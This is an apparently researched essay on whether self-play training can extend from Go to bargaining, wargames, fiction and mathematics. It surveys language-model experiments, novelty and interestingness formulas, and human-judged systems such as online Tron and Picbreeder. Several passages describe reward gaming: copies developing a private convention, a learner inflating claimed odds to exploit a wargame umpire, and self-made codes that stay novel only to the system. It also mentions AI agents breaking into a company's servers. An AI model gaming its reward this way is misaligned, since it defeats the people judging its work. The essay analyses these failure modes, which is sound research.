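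The model didn't get better at bargaining. In original games with people that ended in a deal, scores had almost no correlation with the amount of training (−0.04). Even after ten rounds, just under half of the original games with people ended in a division that couldn't be improved for one player without hurting the other.

Liao and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the transfer. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to develop habits that only its copy understands. And because a language model has learned from text by many different people, playing against itself may be more like playing against a varied population. If so, the model was already anchored to human behaviour before self-play began.

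In the strictly competitive version, the model did develop a private habit of submitting lists of what the *other* player should receive. Two players with exactly opposed interests have little reason to strike a deal, and either can avoid a negative score by claiming every item, so few games gave the model anything to learn from. When both copies submitted the other player's share, the lists still added up, so the copies agreed more and more often. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

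Further self-play could also undo earlier gains. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's successful dialogues from the original game. Two rounds of self-play then raised GPT-3.5's average score with people from 4.2 to 5.8, but the score fell to 3.6 after a third round.

### Strategies written as code

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) draws on a language model's knowledge of human ideas in another way, by having it write strategies as computer programs. One test is Car Tag, in which a pursuer chases an evader across an endless plane. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply. GPT-4o alternates between the two sides, writing 250 programs for each. In most versions of the method, it is given earlier programs and how well they did. A simulator scores each new pair over 100 chases of at most 1,000 steps, each from a random starting point.

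Ordinary self-play adjusts a policy a little at a time and can get stuck where every small change makes it worse. In a pursuit game, a language model can go in one step from a policy that moves in a circle to one that predicts the opponent's path with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking moving objects. The best pursuers matched or beat human-designed ones, and the best evaders matched a good human design.

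Statistical tests couldn't rule out that the differences between programs were due to chance. A version in which GPT-4o was given no results also produced strong pursuers, though its evaders were poor. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned many such methods from textbooks and public code.

Car Tag also keeps most of the properties that made Go easy to learn. It has two sides whose scores always add up to one, and the game takes place entirely in the simulator, so the simulator reproduces it perfectly.

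### Business, policy and war

A company considering a price cut has no such simulator. It can build a model of its rivals, but the model will contain the company's guesses about how they would react, and self-play would find whatever strategy best exploits those guesses. And if profits rise after the price cut, the company can't go back and find out what would have happened without it.

It may take decades to find out whether a pension reform or a military alliance has worked, and by then the circumstances it was meant for may be gone. Meanwhile, the participants can change the rules, which Go players cannot do. For example, a company may buy its rival's main supplier or lobby for a new regulation.

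Wargames let people rehearse decisions like these, in war and elsewhere. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. In a quantitative wargame, players choose from fixed types of moves, and rules determine the effects. In a qualitative wargame, players describe their actions in words, and a moderator decides what happens. The qualitative kind is closer to real strategy because players can take any action possible in real life, but its outcomes depend on someone's judgment, whereas in Go the rules determine them.

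*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint by a researcher who runs a wargaming consultancy, recounts that umpires of army wargames in the 1820s settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement instead, because the rules were too slow for realistic operations. Human judgement was faster here, contrary to what Premise 4 would suggest.

Epstein cites the argument of Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, that the umpire in a wargame is the "dominant player", because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality everyone else sees. A system trained by self-play in a wargame would learn what works on the umpire. This would help in a real crisis only to the extent that the umpire was right about the world.

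### Who decides what a move achieved?

Experts who could serve in wargames are scarce. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling hope language models can ease the shortage. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified them partly by how much creativity they allow players and umpires. They argue that language models are quickly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. Training a model beyond expert level by self-play would require an umpire able to recognise the improvement.

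In Snow Globe, a system built by Hogan and Brennen, a language model can be the umpire. In one test, other copies of the model played the leaders of two fictional countries that both wanted the same province. The umpire was told to combine the leaders' plans into a story of what happened next, with unexpected consequences. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run out of 20 when both leaders had orders to avoid war no matter what, in 4 when one leader was willing to start a war, and in 14 when both were. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the exact frequencies much.

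Snow Globe ran a tabletop exercise in less than a minute on a consumer graphics card, while a small group takes twenty minutes or more. But the umpire's stories only have to be plausible. Hogan and Brennen consider hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, essential to the job because the umpire has to invent events that no player planned.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game, organised with the CIA, in which six people handled a geopolitical crisis with the help of AI assistants. In a survey afterwards, three-quarters of respondents said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered, and all agreed that it "seemed accurate". The players evidently found the advice useful, but it is harder to know whether the advice was good, because the fictional crisis had no real outcome. Commentators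 in Defense One (2025) consider AI relatively sound in wargames on familiar topics, where people can cross-check the results, and riskier on unfamiliar ones. But a new strategy would be most valuable on unfamiliar topics.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used a formula instead of an umpire. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and each model faced a copy of itself in one of them. Every turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, although both sides also lost forces by fighting. A side with a large enough lead won the game. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal. Payne didn't train the models on the results, but a system that learned by self-play under this formula would have a strong incentive to escalate, whether or not escalation works in real crises.

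The ranking of the models also depended on whether Payne gave the crisis a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one.

Epstein measured how much the outcomes of actions depend on the umpire. He took 378 actions from nine games of an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the exercise, the player states an action's chance of success, the umpire turns this into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same and changed only the umpire.

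Running the same umpire a second time changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, and 14 to 16% when the models set the target themselves. A panel of four models disagreed with the rulebook about 40 of the 378 actions, but the total number of successes differed by only eight, so checking only the success rate would have missed most of the disagreement. The study measured consistency, so it can't show which rulings were right.

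The rulebook always gives the same ruling, but a learner could easily exploit it. The target depends on the odds the player claims, so an action with a stated 60% chance of success needs a 9, and one with a stated 95% chance needs only a 2. The player also gets a bonus of up to three points for listing more arguments for the action than against it. Epstein's players followed a fixed script, so they couldn't exploit this, but a system trained by self-play would probably soon claim that every plan was almost certain to work and had no drawbacks. The models that set their own targets gave much less weight to the claimed odds, so inflating them would have worked less well, but these models' rulings were also the least consistent.

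## Can newness and interest be measured by a formula?

If a formula could pick out the new and interesting stories, theorems or plans, Premise 3 would be false, because a program could score them as easily as it scores a game of Go, without waiting for a reader. Researchers have proposed such formulas since the 1970s.

### Hand-written rules

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. It began with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb. All it did was fill in missing information about its concepts, such as examples, and define new ones. The list of possible tasks grew quickly, so AM needed a way to decide which to do next.

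Each task came with one or more reasons for doing it, and the rule that proposed a reason also rated it from 0 to 1,000. If the ratings are R₁, R₂ and so on, the task's priority was

√(R₁² + R₂² + …)/1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C),

where the first factor could not exceed 1. A, F and C are the values of the type of action, the type of information sought and the concept involved. Lenat's example is the task of checking the known examples of prime numbers. Four reasons with ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500 make the first factor 0.648. If A = 100, F = 700 and C = 800, the second factor is 630, so the priority is 408.

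Lenat set A and F by hand and wrote every rule that rated a reason. He never had to revise his first guess at the formula, and he concluded that its exact form hardly mattered as long as better reasons and better concepts raised the priority. But AM could not detect when two reasons were really the same. If the reason rated 500 is repeated in different words, the priority rises from 408 to 516, even though the repetition adds no information about prime numbers.

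The rules did lead AM to good ideas. One rule was to take any operation and study the inputs that give extreme outputs. When AM applied it to the operation that lists a number's divisors, it produced the set of numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. The same step also produced the set of numbers with no divisors, which is empty, and the set with exactly one, which contains only 1. The rule gave AM no way to tell that the primes were the valuable set.

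AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat counted about 130 as reasonable to explore, including some two dozen significant ones, and called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". At one point AM rated composing operations as interesting, so it composed the composition operation with itself, and then composed the result with itself. Lenat had to add a rule against this kind of repetition.

It is hard to say how much of the success came from the program itself. Lenat got many of the rules from mathematicians and described them as compiled hindsight. While AM ran, it displayed its top few tasks, and the user could send it to a different one. Because his rules or the user's hints might have unintentionally led AM to an idea, Lenat counted an idea as new only if neither he nor the user had known it beforehand. In *AM*, a critique of the project, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) still found its techniques "somewhat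 obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

The person's taste wasn't always better than the program's, though. AM spent a lot of time on numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat was unhappy because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. He later developed a small theory of these numbers, and then found that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915 and noticed the same regularity that AM had found.

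AM moved from sets to numbers to primes, but it didn't get much further. Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this was because it couldn't find powerful new rules for the fields it opened up. The criteria for a promising idea about sets were of limited help with prime numbers. They also credit much of AM's early success to Lisp, the programming language in which it wrote its definitions. Lisp has mathematical roots, so a small change to a definition often yields another meaningful one, which is seldom true of a small random change to a short story.

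### Distance from earlier results

Novelty search, which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, makes no attempt to judge quality. It scores a new result x by its average distance from the k earlier results that are most like it:

novelty(x) = (d(x, y₁) + d(x, y₂) + … + d(x, yₖ))/k.

Here y₁ to yₖ are those earlier results, and d is a measure of distance that the designer has to choose.

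Rewarding newness can work surprisingly well in a maze. A robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit may enter a dead end right beside the exit and stay there, because every way out leads further away at first. A robot rewarded for ending up somewhere new will get little reward for returning to that dead end, so it will try other places and may reach the exit sooner. Stanley and Lehman argue more generally that the steps towards a great result often look nothing like the result.

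The walls of the maze do much of the work here. They limit where the robot can go, so reaching a new place usually requires some skill. A writer faces no such walls. Suppose a program has three earlier stories and must score two new ones with k = 2:

| | Words | Characters in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier story A | 1,000 | 2 |
| Earlier story B | 1,100 | 3 |
| Earlier story C | 1,200 | 4 |
| Copy of C with "very" added 10,000 times | 11,200 | 4 |
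| Original story | 1,100 | 6 |

If d is the difference in length, the padded copy scores (10,000 + 10,100)/2 = 10,050, and the original story scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50. If d is the difference in the number of characters in the story, the padded copy scores 0.5 and the original story 2.5. The second distance gives a more sensible ranking, but a system in training would soon learn to win by writing a list of 500 names. A more sophisticated distance would make such tricks harder to find, but a page of random letters would still score well because it is far from every good story on almost any measure.

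Novelty search is still useful for catching repetition. It would have given low scores to most of the ten near-identical reflections on a book that Karpathy complained about. But being unlike earlier results isn't enough to make something worth reading. Stanley and Lehman themselves suggested that a notion of interestingness should guide the search for novelty, as Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*.

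### Bits saved

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, tries to supply that notion by looking at what the observer learns. Imagine a learner that stores everything it has observed and keeps searching for shorter ways to record it. Whenever it finds one, it earns a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

reward = (bits needed under the old model) − (bits needed under the new model),

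where both models describe the same data. Newton's law of gravity, for example, shortened the record of every falling apple, because anyone who knew the law could work out most of the apple's path instead of writing it down. Einstein's theory then accounted for deviations that Newton's had left unexplained. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the description is getting shorter. Interest is thus the rate at which beauty grows.

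Suppose a learner has a record of 1,000 coin tosses. If it assumes that the coin is fair, it needs one bit per toss. If it knows that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, it can use shorter codes for likely sequences and needs only about 0.469 bits per toss. Leaving out the few bits that it takes to state the coin's bias, the rewards are:

| What the learner observes | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
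|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that always lands heads, as it already knew | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A coin that lands heads 90% of the time, as it has just noticed | 1,000 | 469 | 531 |
| The same record again | 469 | 469 | 0 |

In Schmidhuber's own examples, a robot that always sits in the dark soon has nothing left to learn, and one that watches white noise on a screen never finds anything it could learn. Memorizing the noise wouldn't help, because the model would grow by as many bits as the record shrank. Compression progress would therefore give no reward for the coin-flip question in Brown's example.

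But a learner can be rewarded for learning things that aren't worth knowing. Given a drawer full of coins, each with its own bias, it can toss one coin until it has learned the bias, collect its reward and move on to the next. Schmidhuber could reply that a learner seeking the fastest progress would leave the coins as soon as it could progress faster on something else, such as physics. In self-play, however, the learner makes its own data, and one copy could keep inventing secret codes for the other to crack. Each code would earn a reward because it contained a real pattern that the solver didn't yet know, but no one else would have any reason to care about it.

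The theory also leaves out much of what people get from art. Schmidhuber deliberately excludes pleasure from other sources, such as loving a song because it reminds you of your first kiss. There is also no general method for finding the shortest description of any given data, so the reward depends on what the particular learner notices.

### Information for a limited learner

A paradox about self-play has prompted newer work along these lines. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. In classical information theory, games that a program generates from these rules contain no information beyond the rules and the program's random choices. Yet AlphaGo Zero learned a great deal from such games.

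In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi and colleagues address paradoxes of this kind by assuming the observer has limited computing power. They divide the information in data into a random part and a structured part, and define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure such an observer can extract. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules and would learn nothing from the games. A real learner can't, so it can find a lot of structure in them.

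How much a learner can learn from data also depends on what information it has already been given. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but if it also receives the simulator's code, it may learn little more from them.

Epiplexity explains better than the classical theory why Go games are informative. But as a measure of interest, it has the same gap as compression progress. By design, it ignores whether the structure matters for any particular purpose, so the biases of a million coins could score highly.

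### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness by combining novelty with learning. A system produces a series of results, which they call *artifacts*, and an observer uses the ones seen so far to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, meaning how wrong its prediction of artifact T is after it has seen the first t artifacts, and let E denote an average over random outcomes. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

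- **Novelty.** However many artifacts the observer has studied, and whichever later one you pick, a still later one is even harder to predict: for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the series makes every later artifact easier to predict: for all T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

One of their examples is a student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose that her loss on paper T after reading t papers is T − t/2:

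| Papers read | Loss on paper 3 | Loss on paper 4 | Loss on paper 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The numbers increase along each row, so the papers are novel, and decrease down each column, so they are learnable. If both patterns continue forever, the laboratory is open-ended for her.

A television that shows only random noise fails this test. If each dot on the screen can take 256 equally likely shades, someone who has learned this needs eight bits to record each dot, however long they have watched. Later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so there is no novelty.

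Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to a new channel at random, and the channels are unrelated. Each switch may bring something unexpected, but the series isn't learnable, because having watched the earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one. The definition therefore excludes both televisions, whereas novelty search with a badly chosen distance measure might reward either.

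AlphaGo's successive policies do better because later versions win with moves that professionals would have thought very unlikely, which makes them novel to human experts. People who study the program's games also improve their results against it, which suggests that the series is learnable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo is open-ended for human players, but only within Go. They suspect this is largely because people invented the game, so anything new within it is likely to mean something to human players.

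This evidence doesn't show that the definition is strictly met. Learnability requires every additional artifact to help predict every later one, and no one has checked this for AlphaGo. Taken literally, this requirement would disqualify a series of papers on map colouring if Kempe's flawed proof made the next paper harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues accept that the condition is strict and suggest a version in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise.

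Nobody can watch a series forever, so they also define open-endedness up to a time limit. DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. A language model that has finished training on a fixed body of text does not count as open-ended, for much the same reason as the noisy television, since an observer could eventually learn everything the text made predictable. They say this argument may not cover models that developers keep retraining, or models that combine ideas given in a prompt.

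Even if a system passes, the definition describes the whole series and doesn't score individual stories, so a trainer couldn't use it as a reward without adding to it.

### Whose interest counts?

Neither condition includes the word "interesting". Hughes and colleagues account for interest through the observer's choice of loss, which determines the features of an artifact that the observer tries to predict. For example, a student reading a paper will probably try to predict its method and ignore its font.

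Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design novel but could never learn the principles behind them. An engineering student would find the designs both novel and learnable. An alien who knew far more about aircraft could understand them easily but wouldn't find them new. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student.

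The definition also gives different answers for Go, depending on the observer. An oracle who knows perfect play, and who tries to predict how often each new version of AlphaZero will beat the oracle, never finds a version novel. An average player eventually finds the program's style too strange to learn from.

The choice of loss can matter even when the observer stays the same. If the oracle tried to predict AlphaZero's exact moves instead of its results, some versions might well surprise it, because knowing the best move doesn't tell you which mistake a player will make. Or suppose two people read the same endless series of novels, one trying to predict the plots and the other the number of commas on each page. If the plots repeat while the commas follow an ever more intricate pattern, the series could be open-ended for the person who counts commas and tedious for the other.

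The one restriction Hughes and colleagues place on the loss is that the observer must fix it before knowing anything about the system. This stops someone from ignoring the system's artifacts and grading their own instead, but it still allows a loss that only counts commas.

They also leave open whether all reasonable observers might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. This could happen if the observers' predictions all came to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealized way of predicting that considers every explanation a computer could run and favours the simpler ones. But the observers would then agree about what is predictable, and two people who made identical forecasts about both plots and commas could still disagree about which mattered.

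Hughes and colleagues think a system could avoid the question of who judges by being its own observer. They give AlphaGo as an example, since it learns from surprises that its own search finds. But the rules of Go also determine who wins, so the program can learn whether a surprising move helped. A system that wrote stories for itself might develop something like the private habit that GPT-3.5 picked up in the competitive version of Deal or No Deal. Its stories could stay novel and learnable to itself, and so still meet the definition, long after they had become gibberish to everyone else.

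Hughes and colleagues don't want such a system. They give priority to human observers, partly for safety, and warn that a system exploring all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems. Measuring open-endedness with the formula still requires a judge, so they suggest asking people how novel and learnable the artifacts are, or asking a language model, as a system called OMNI does.

### Learning a measure from mathematicians

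A formula might still work if people's choices determined what went into it. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a program that, like AM, builds new concepts from old ones. The program combines known definitions according to fixed rules, proposes conjectures and passes them to an automatic prover. It chooses which concepts to develop using a short piece of code that scores how interesting each one is.

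The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write this code. Each version guided the program for a minute at a time and earned a point whenever the program reached one of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook. The language model then saw some of the most successful versions and wrote new ones. In a method called EvoAbstract, it also collected useful code fragments to reuse. The table gives the average number of these 180 items the program found per run.

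| How the program chose what to develop | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Hand-written novelty score | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Hand-written simplicity score | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Best of 64 scores that GPT-4o wrote without feedback | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Evolved score | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Evolved score with reusable fragments | 9.6 | 24.0 |

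Novelty did little better than chance, while learning from results more than doubled the best hand-written score when the program started from arithmetic. From that start, the program reached the concept of a prime number. But it rated equality far too highly, which led to many redundant statements, and it found few of the conjectures on the list.

This reward is as quick and exact as the result of a Go game, but only because people had already decided what belonged on the list. An important theorem that isn't in any textbook would get no reward. The experiment shows that code can learn to steer towards ideas that people already value. The same code might also help find valuable ideas that people don't yet know, but rediscovery can't test that.

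In the preprint *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) learned from a much larger set of choices, made by contributors to Mathlib, a library of theorems written in a form a computer can check. Contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, put some on lists of important theorems, and refer to some by name, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff treated each of these choices as a sign of interest and fitted a weighted sum of features to predict it. The features included the lengths of the statement and the proof, and how many layers of earlier results the proof rested on.

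To test the formula, Gangloff took pairs of theorems from the same area of mathematics, one that people had singled out and one that they hadn't. Guessing would rank the singled-out theorem first 50% of the time. The formula did so in 78% of pairs for main results and 83% each for listed and named theorems. No single feature did as well. One popular measure, the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement, was right in 67 to 69% of pairs. That ratio could mislead because a routine calculation can also score high. For example, the product of two 30-digit numbers takes one line to state and many to work out step by step.

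Gangloff's other findings are more encouraging than the record of earlier formulas would suggest:

- Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem added almost nothing to the predictions. Whatever the formula picks up is there as soon as someone has proved the theorem, so there is no need to wait and see.
- A single set of weights retained 91 to 99% of the predictive power above chance for all three signs of interest. It favoured theorems whose proofs were long for their statements, rested on many layers of earlier work and drew on several areas.
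- The weights partly carried over to two other libraries with different contributors and conventions.
- When trained on the lists of important theorems as they stood at an earlier date, the formula typically ranked later additions above nearly 90% of the other candidates.

The last result may partly reflect which famous theorems the curators hadn't yet added. Being singled out is also an imperfect sign of interest, as Gangloff acknowledges, since a contributor might highlight a theorem because it is useful for teaching.

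The formula relies heavily on the unusual amount of detail in these libraries, where every step of a proof is explicit. In ordinary research papers, features of the statement alone identified in only 53% of pairs which theorem the authors had mentioned in their introduction. Features of the proof raised this to 63%, but fiction and strategy have no proofs to measure.

New definitions were harder to judge than theorems, even within Mathlib. Features available when a definition was written picked out the main definition in 61% of pairs, while later use did so in 68%. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it lets them do afterwards, so it may be impossible to judge a new one quickly, however good the formula is. This matters because inventing good definitions is a large part of exploring new mathematics.

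The test most relevant to self-play used theorems written by a machine. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, for example by weakening the conclusion or covering only a special case. The formula ranked the original above all its variants in 62% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. But this success came from features that measured how well the theorem fitted the text before it in the file. The contributor had written that text knowing which theorem was coming, so the original tended to fit it better than the variants did. Without these features, the formula chose the original in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. When Gangloff left one type of variant out of the fitting, the formula did little better than chance on that type. A system training itself to maximize the formula could invent types of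 dull theorem that the fitting had not included.

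## How slow are human judges, and what have systems guided by them achieved?

No formula yet picks out interesting work reliably, so a system learning to write fiction or do research would need people to judge its results. A rough calculation using assumed figures for the judges shows how much longer this could take than scoring games of Go.

AlphaGo Zero got the results of 4.9 million self-play games within three days. If a hundred people judged short pieces of writing for eight hours a day, spending five minutes on each piece, they would give 9,600 verdicts a day and take about 510 days to reach 4.9 million. If an expert needs 12 hours to judge a research paper and works 2,000 hours a year, judging 4.9 million papers would take that expert 29,400 years.

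But other tasks may need far fewer verdicts than Go did, because a language model, unlike AlphaGo Zero, doesn't start from scratch. GPT-3.5 learned to follow the rules of Deal or No Deal in about 5,000 games, and the hundred judges could give that many verdicts in about half a day. Learning to write a better novel might take many more verdicts.

### How much information is in a verdict?

The calculation also treats every verdict as if it were worth the same as a win or a loss. A choice between two stories carries at most one bit of information, as does the result of a game between equals. A ranking can carry more. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to put n items in order, so a ranking of n items carries at most log₂(n!) bits. The table shows how much a judge could provide after reading ten stories:

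| What the judge does with the ten stories | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| Picks the best one | 3.3 bits |
| Compares them in five separate pairs | 5 bits |
| Marks each one as good or bad | 10 bits |
| Ranks all ten | 21.8 bits |

If the hundred judges ranked pieces in groups of ten instead of marking each one as good or bad, they could provide 4.9 million bits in about 234 days instead of 510. Ranking a hundred pieces at once would be even more efficient, at 5.2 bits per piece, but few people could keep a hundred stories in mind.

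These are upper limits, and a judge who makes mistakes provides less information. If she picks the better of two stories 80% of the time, each choice provides only about 0.28 bits about which one is better. But a reader can also explain her verdict. If she says she had guessed the ending by page two, the writer knows what to fix. AlphaGo Zero also learned from more than one bit per game, because its search gave it a target for every move.

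### Reading, queueing and finding out later

Judges need time to read a piece of work, and the work may also have to wait until a suitable judge is free. Sometimes nobody can know yet what a result is worth. In 1763, Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders that became part of RSA encryption in 1977. No panel of judges in 1763, however large, could have considered that use. New definitions in Mathlib pose a milder form of the same problem, because they are easier to judge once people have used them.

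These delays add up when each round of training depends on verdicts from the round before. Suppose training takes 100 rounds and there are enough judges to read everything in a round at the same time. At five minutes a round, the reading takes just over eight hours. If each round also has to wait a day for judges to become available, training takes more than three months. If each round has to wait a year to find out whether its results were any good, training takes 100 years. Hiring more judges shortens the wait for an available judge, but not the time it takes to find out whether a result was good.

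### Evolving programs against visitors to a website

In September 1997, researchers at Brandeis University put the game Tron online, where visitors played it against evolving programs. Funes, Sklar and colleagues describe the first 82 days in *Animal-Animat Coevolution* (1998). In Tron, which comes from a 1982 Disney film, two motorcycles move at a constant speed, leaving solid walls behind them, and the first to crash into a wall loses. Because Tron is a closed game, the visitors were opponents and didn't have to judge anything. But relying on them made each result slow to obtain, so the experiment shows how far a system can get with little human contact.

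Each program was a short formula that calculated from the distances to the nearest walls whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. The researchers improved the programs with an *evolutionary algorithm*, which keeps the best candidates and recombines parts of them to make new ones. In earlier experiments, self-play alone had often led to a stalemate that the researchers call "live and let live", in which both programs moved in tight spirals, as far from each other as possible, and stopped improving.

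The online version therefore used two populations:

- A hundred programs played against visitors, and the server picked one at random for each game. Once every newcomer had played at least ten games and every other program at least five, the server replaced the ten programs with the worst scores.
- The replacements came from a separate population of 1,000 programs, which evolved through self-play while the first group waited for visitors. This population played about 25,000 games an hour, whereas the visitors played a few hundred a day.

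A program's win rate against people depended partly on which visitors it happened to meet. To correct for this, the researchers calculated its score by adding up the following quantity for every visitor it had played:

(share of her games against this program that she lost − share of all her games that she lost) × (1 − e^(−n/10)),

where n is the number of games she has played in total. If a visitor has lost 8 of her 20 games, but 3 of her 4 against one program, she adds (0.75 − 0.40) × (1 − e^(−2)), or about 0.30, to that program's score. The last factor gives less weight to visitors who have played only a few games.

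The programs played 37,295 games against people in those 82 days. AlphaGo Zero played about that many against itself every 33 minutes. The programs' win rate rose from roughly 28% to 55%, which understates their progress because the visitors were also learning. In the first ten games of each visitor who played at least ten, the programs' win rate rose from around 40% to nearly 74%.

The site stayed online for years. Funes reports in *Evolution as Learning* that the system as a whole began worse than 70% of the human players and ended among the best 5%. People still learned much faster. Funes reports in *Human Behavior* that the 78 visitors who played at least 400 games improved about as much over those games as the system did over some 100,000 games against people. A better learner might therefore have needed far fewer games.

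Self-play produced all the new programs, but it poorly predicted which would do well against people. Every new program had been a top performer against other programs, yet some were very good against people and others very bad. Ten control programs that had evolved without any human involvement varied just as widely. One had won 97% of its games against a test set of other programs and another only 47%, but the two did about equally well against people. In *Adapting to the Real Problem*, Funes reports that the average new program was weaker than the system as a whole, and concludes that self-play alone could not have taken the system any further. The system reached expert level because results against people showed which new programs to keep.

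Between about the 170,000th and 220,000th games, selection brought no improvement, which Funes blames on the original scoring formula. Performance rose again once the server began selecting programs by a statistical rating of their strength. As Premise 1 would suggest, roughly 50,000 slow human games were of little use while the score was inaccurate.

### Breeding pictures

Visitors to the website Picbreeder judged images by taste. Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe it in *Picbreeder* as an online community whose members evolve images and build on one another's work. Over seven years, more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 images, or just under four a day, according to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

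A user chose the images she liked from a small set, and the software varied them to produce the next set. Each image came from a small network of simple mathematical functions, which calculated a shade of grey for every point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Some of these functions, such as the bell curve, are symmetrical, so even a small network could easily draw a face or a butterfly. Once a user was satisfied, she could publish her image for others to develop further.

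One well-known result was a skull, which emerged after 74 generations. Its ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users had kept those images because they liked them, without knowing that they would lead to a skull. Each generation had 15 images, so the line of descent involved only about 1,100. If users chose one image each time, their 74 choices carried at most 289 bits of information.

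In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same software could find such images again if a fast automatic score replaced the users. They chose six Picbreeder images as targets and scored each candidate by how closely its shading matched the target. For each target they ran the search 20 times, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

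| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Each failed attempt at the skull scored 4.5 million images, about 4,000 times the number in the skull's line of descent on Picbreeder.

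Woolley and Stanley argue that the search failed because it rewarded resemblance to the target at every step. For roughly the first seven generations, the ancestors of the original eye looked nothing like an eye, so the search would have rejected them. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have penalized them even more. Even the successful runs tended to build the image piece by piece, which led to clumsy networks. The new versions of the crescent used about 20 functions, compared with seven in the original.

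The comparison is somewhat unfair to the automatic search, because it had to find a particular image, while Picbreeder's users came across the skull unasked, as one of many images people might have liked. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that people struggle with targets as well. Users who came to the site wanting a specific image often found it frustrating, and evolving the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. The users' advantage was that they could change their goal whenever something good turned up.

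The experiment still matters for the argument about self-play because it shows that a score can be fast without being useful. The automatic score was fast and measured resemblance reasonably well. In a preliminary test, Woolley and Stanley gave the search the right network structure for the simple pattern, so that it only had to adjust five numbers, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. But for the harder images, resemblance to the final result was a bad guide to which early images to keep.

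Users' choices in Picbreeder improved particular images, but the system didn't build a model of what people like, so the next user had to start judging again. A reward model trained on those choices could have used them to judge new images.

### When judges get tired

Picbreeder uses *interactive evolutionary computation*, in which a person's judgement replaces the scoring formula of an evolutionary algorithm. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) surveys about 250 papers on the method, with uses from composing jazz to designing cars. Sometimes only one person can be the judge. When a hearing aid is being adjusted, for example, only the wearer knows how it sounds.

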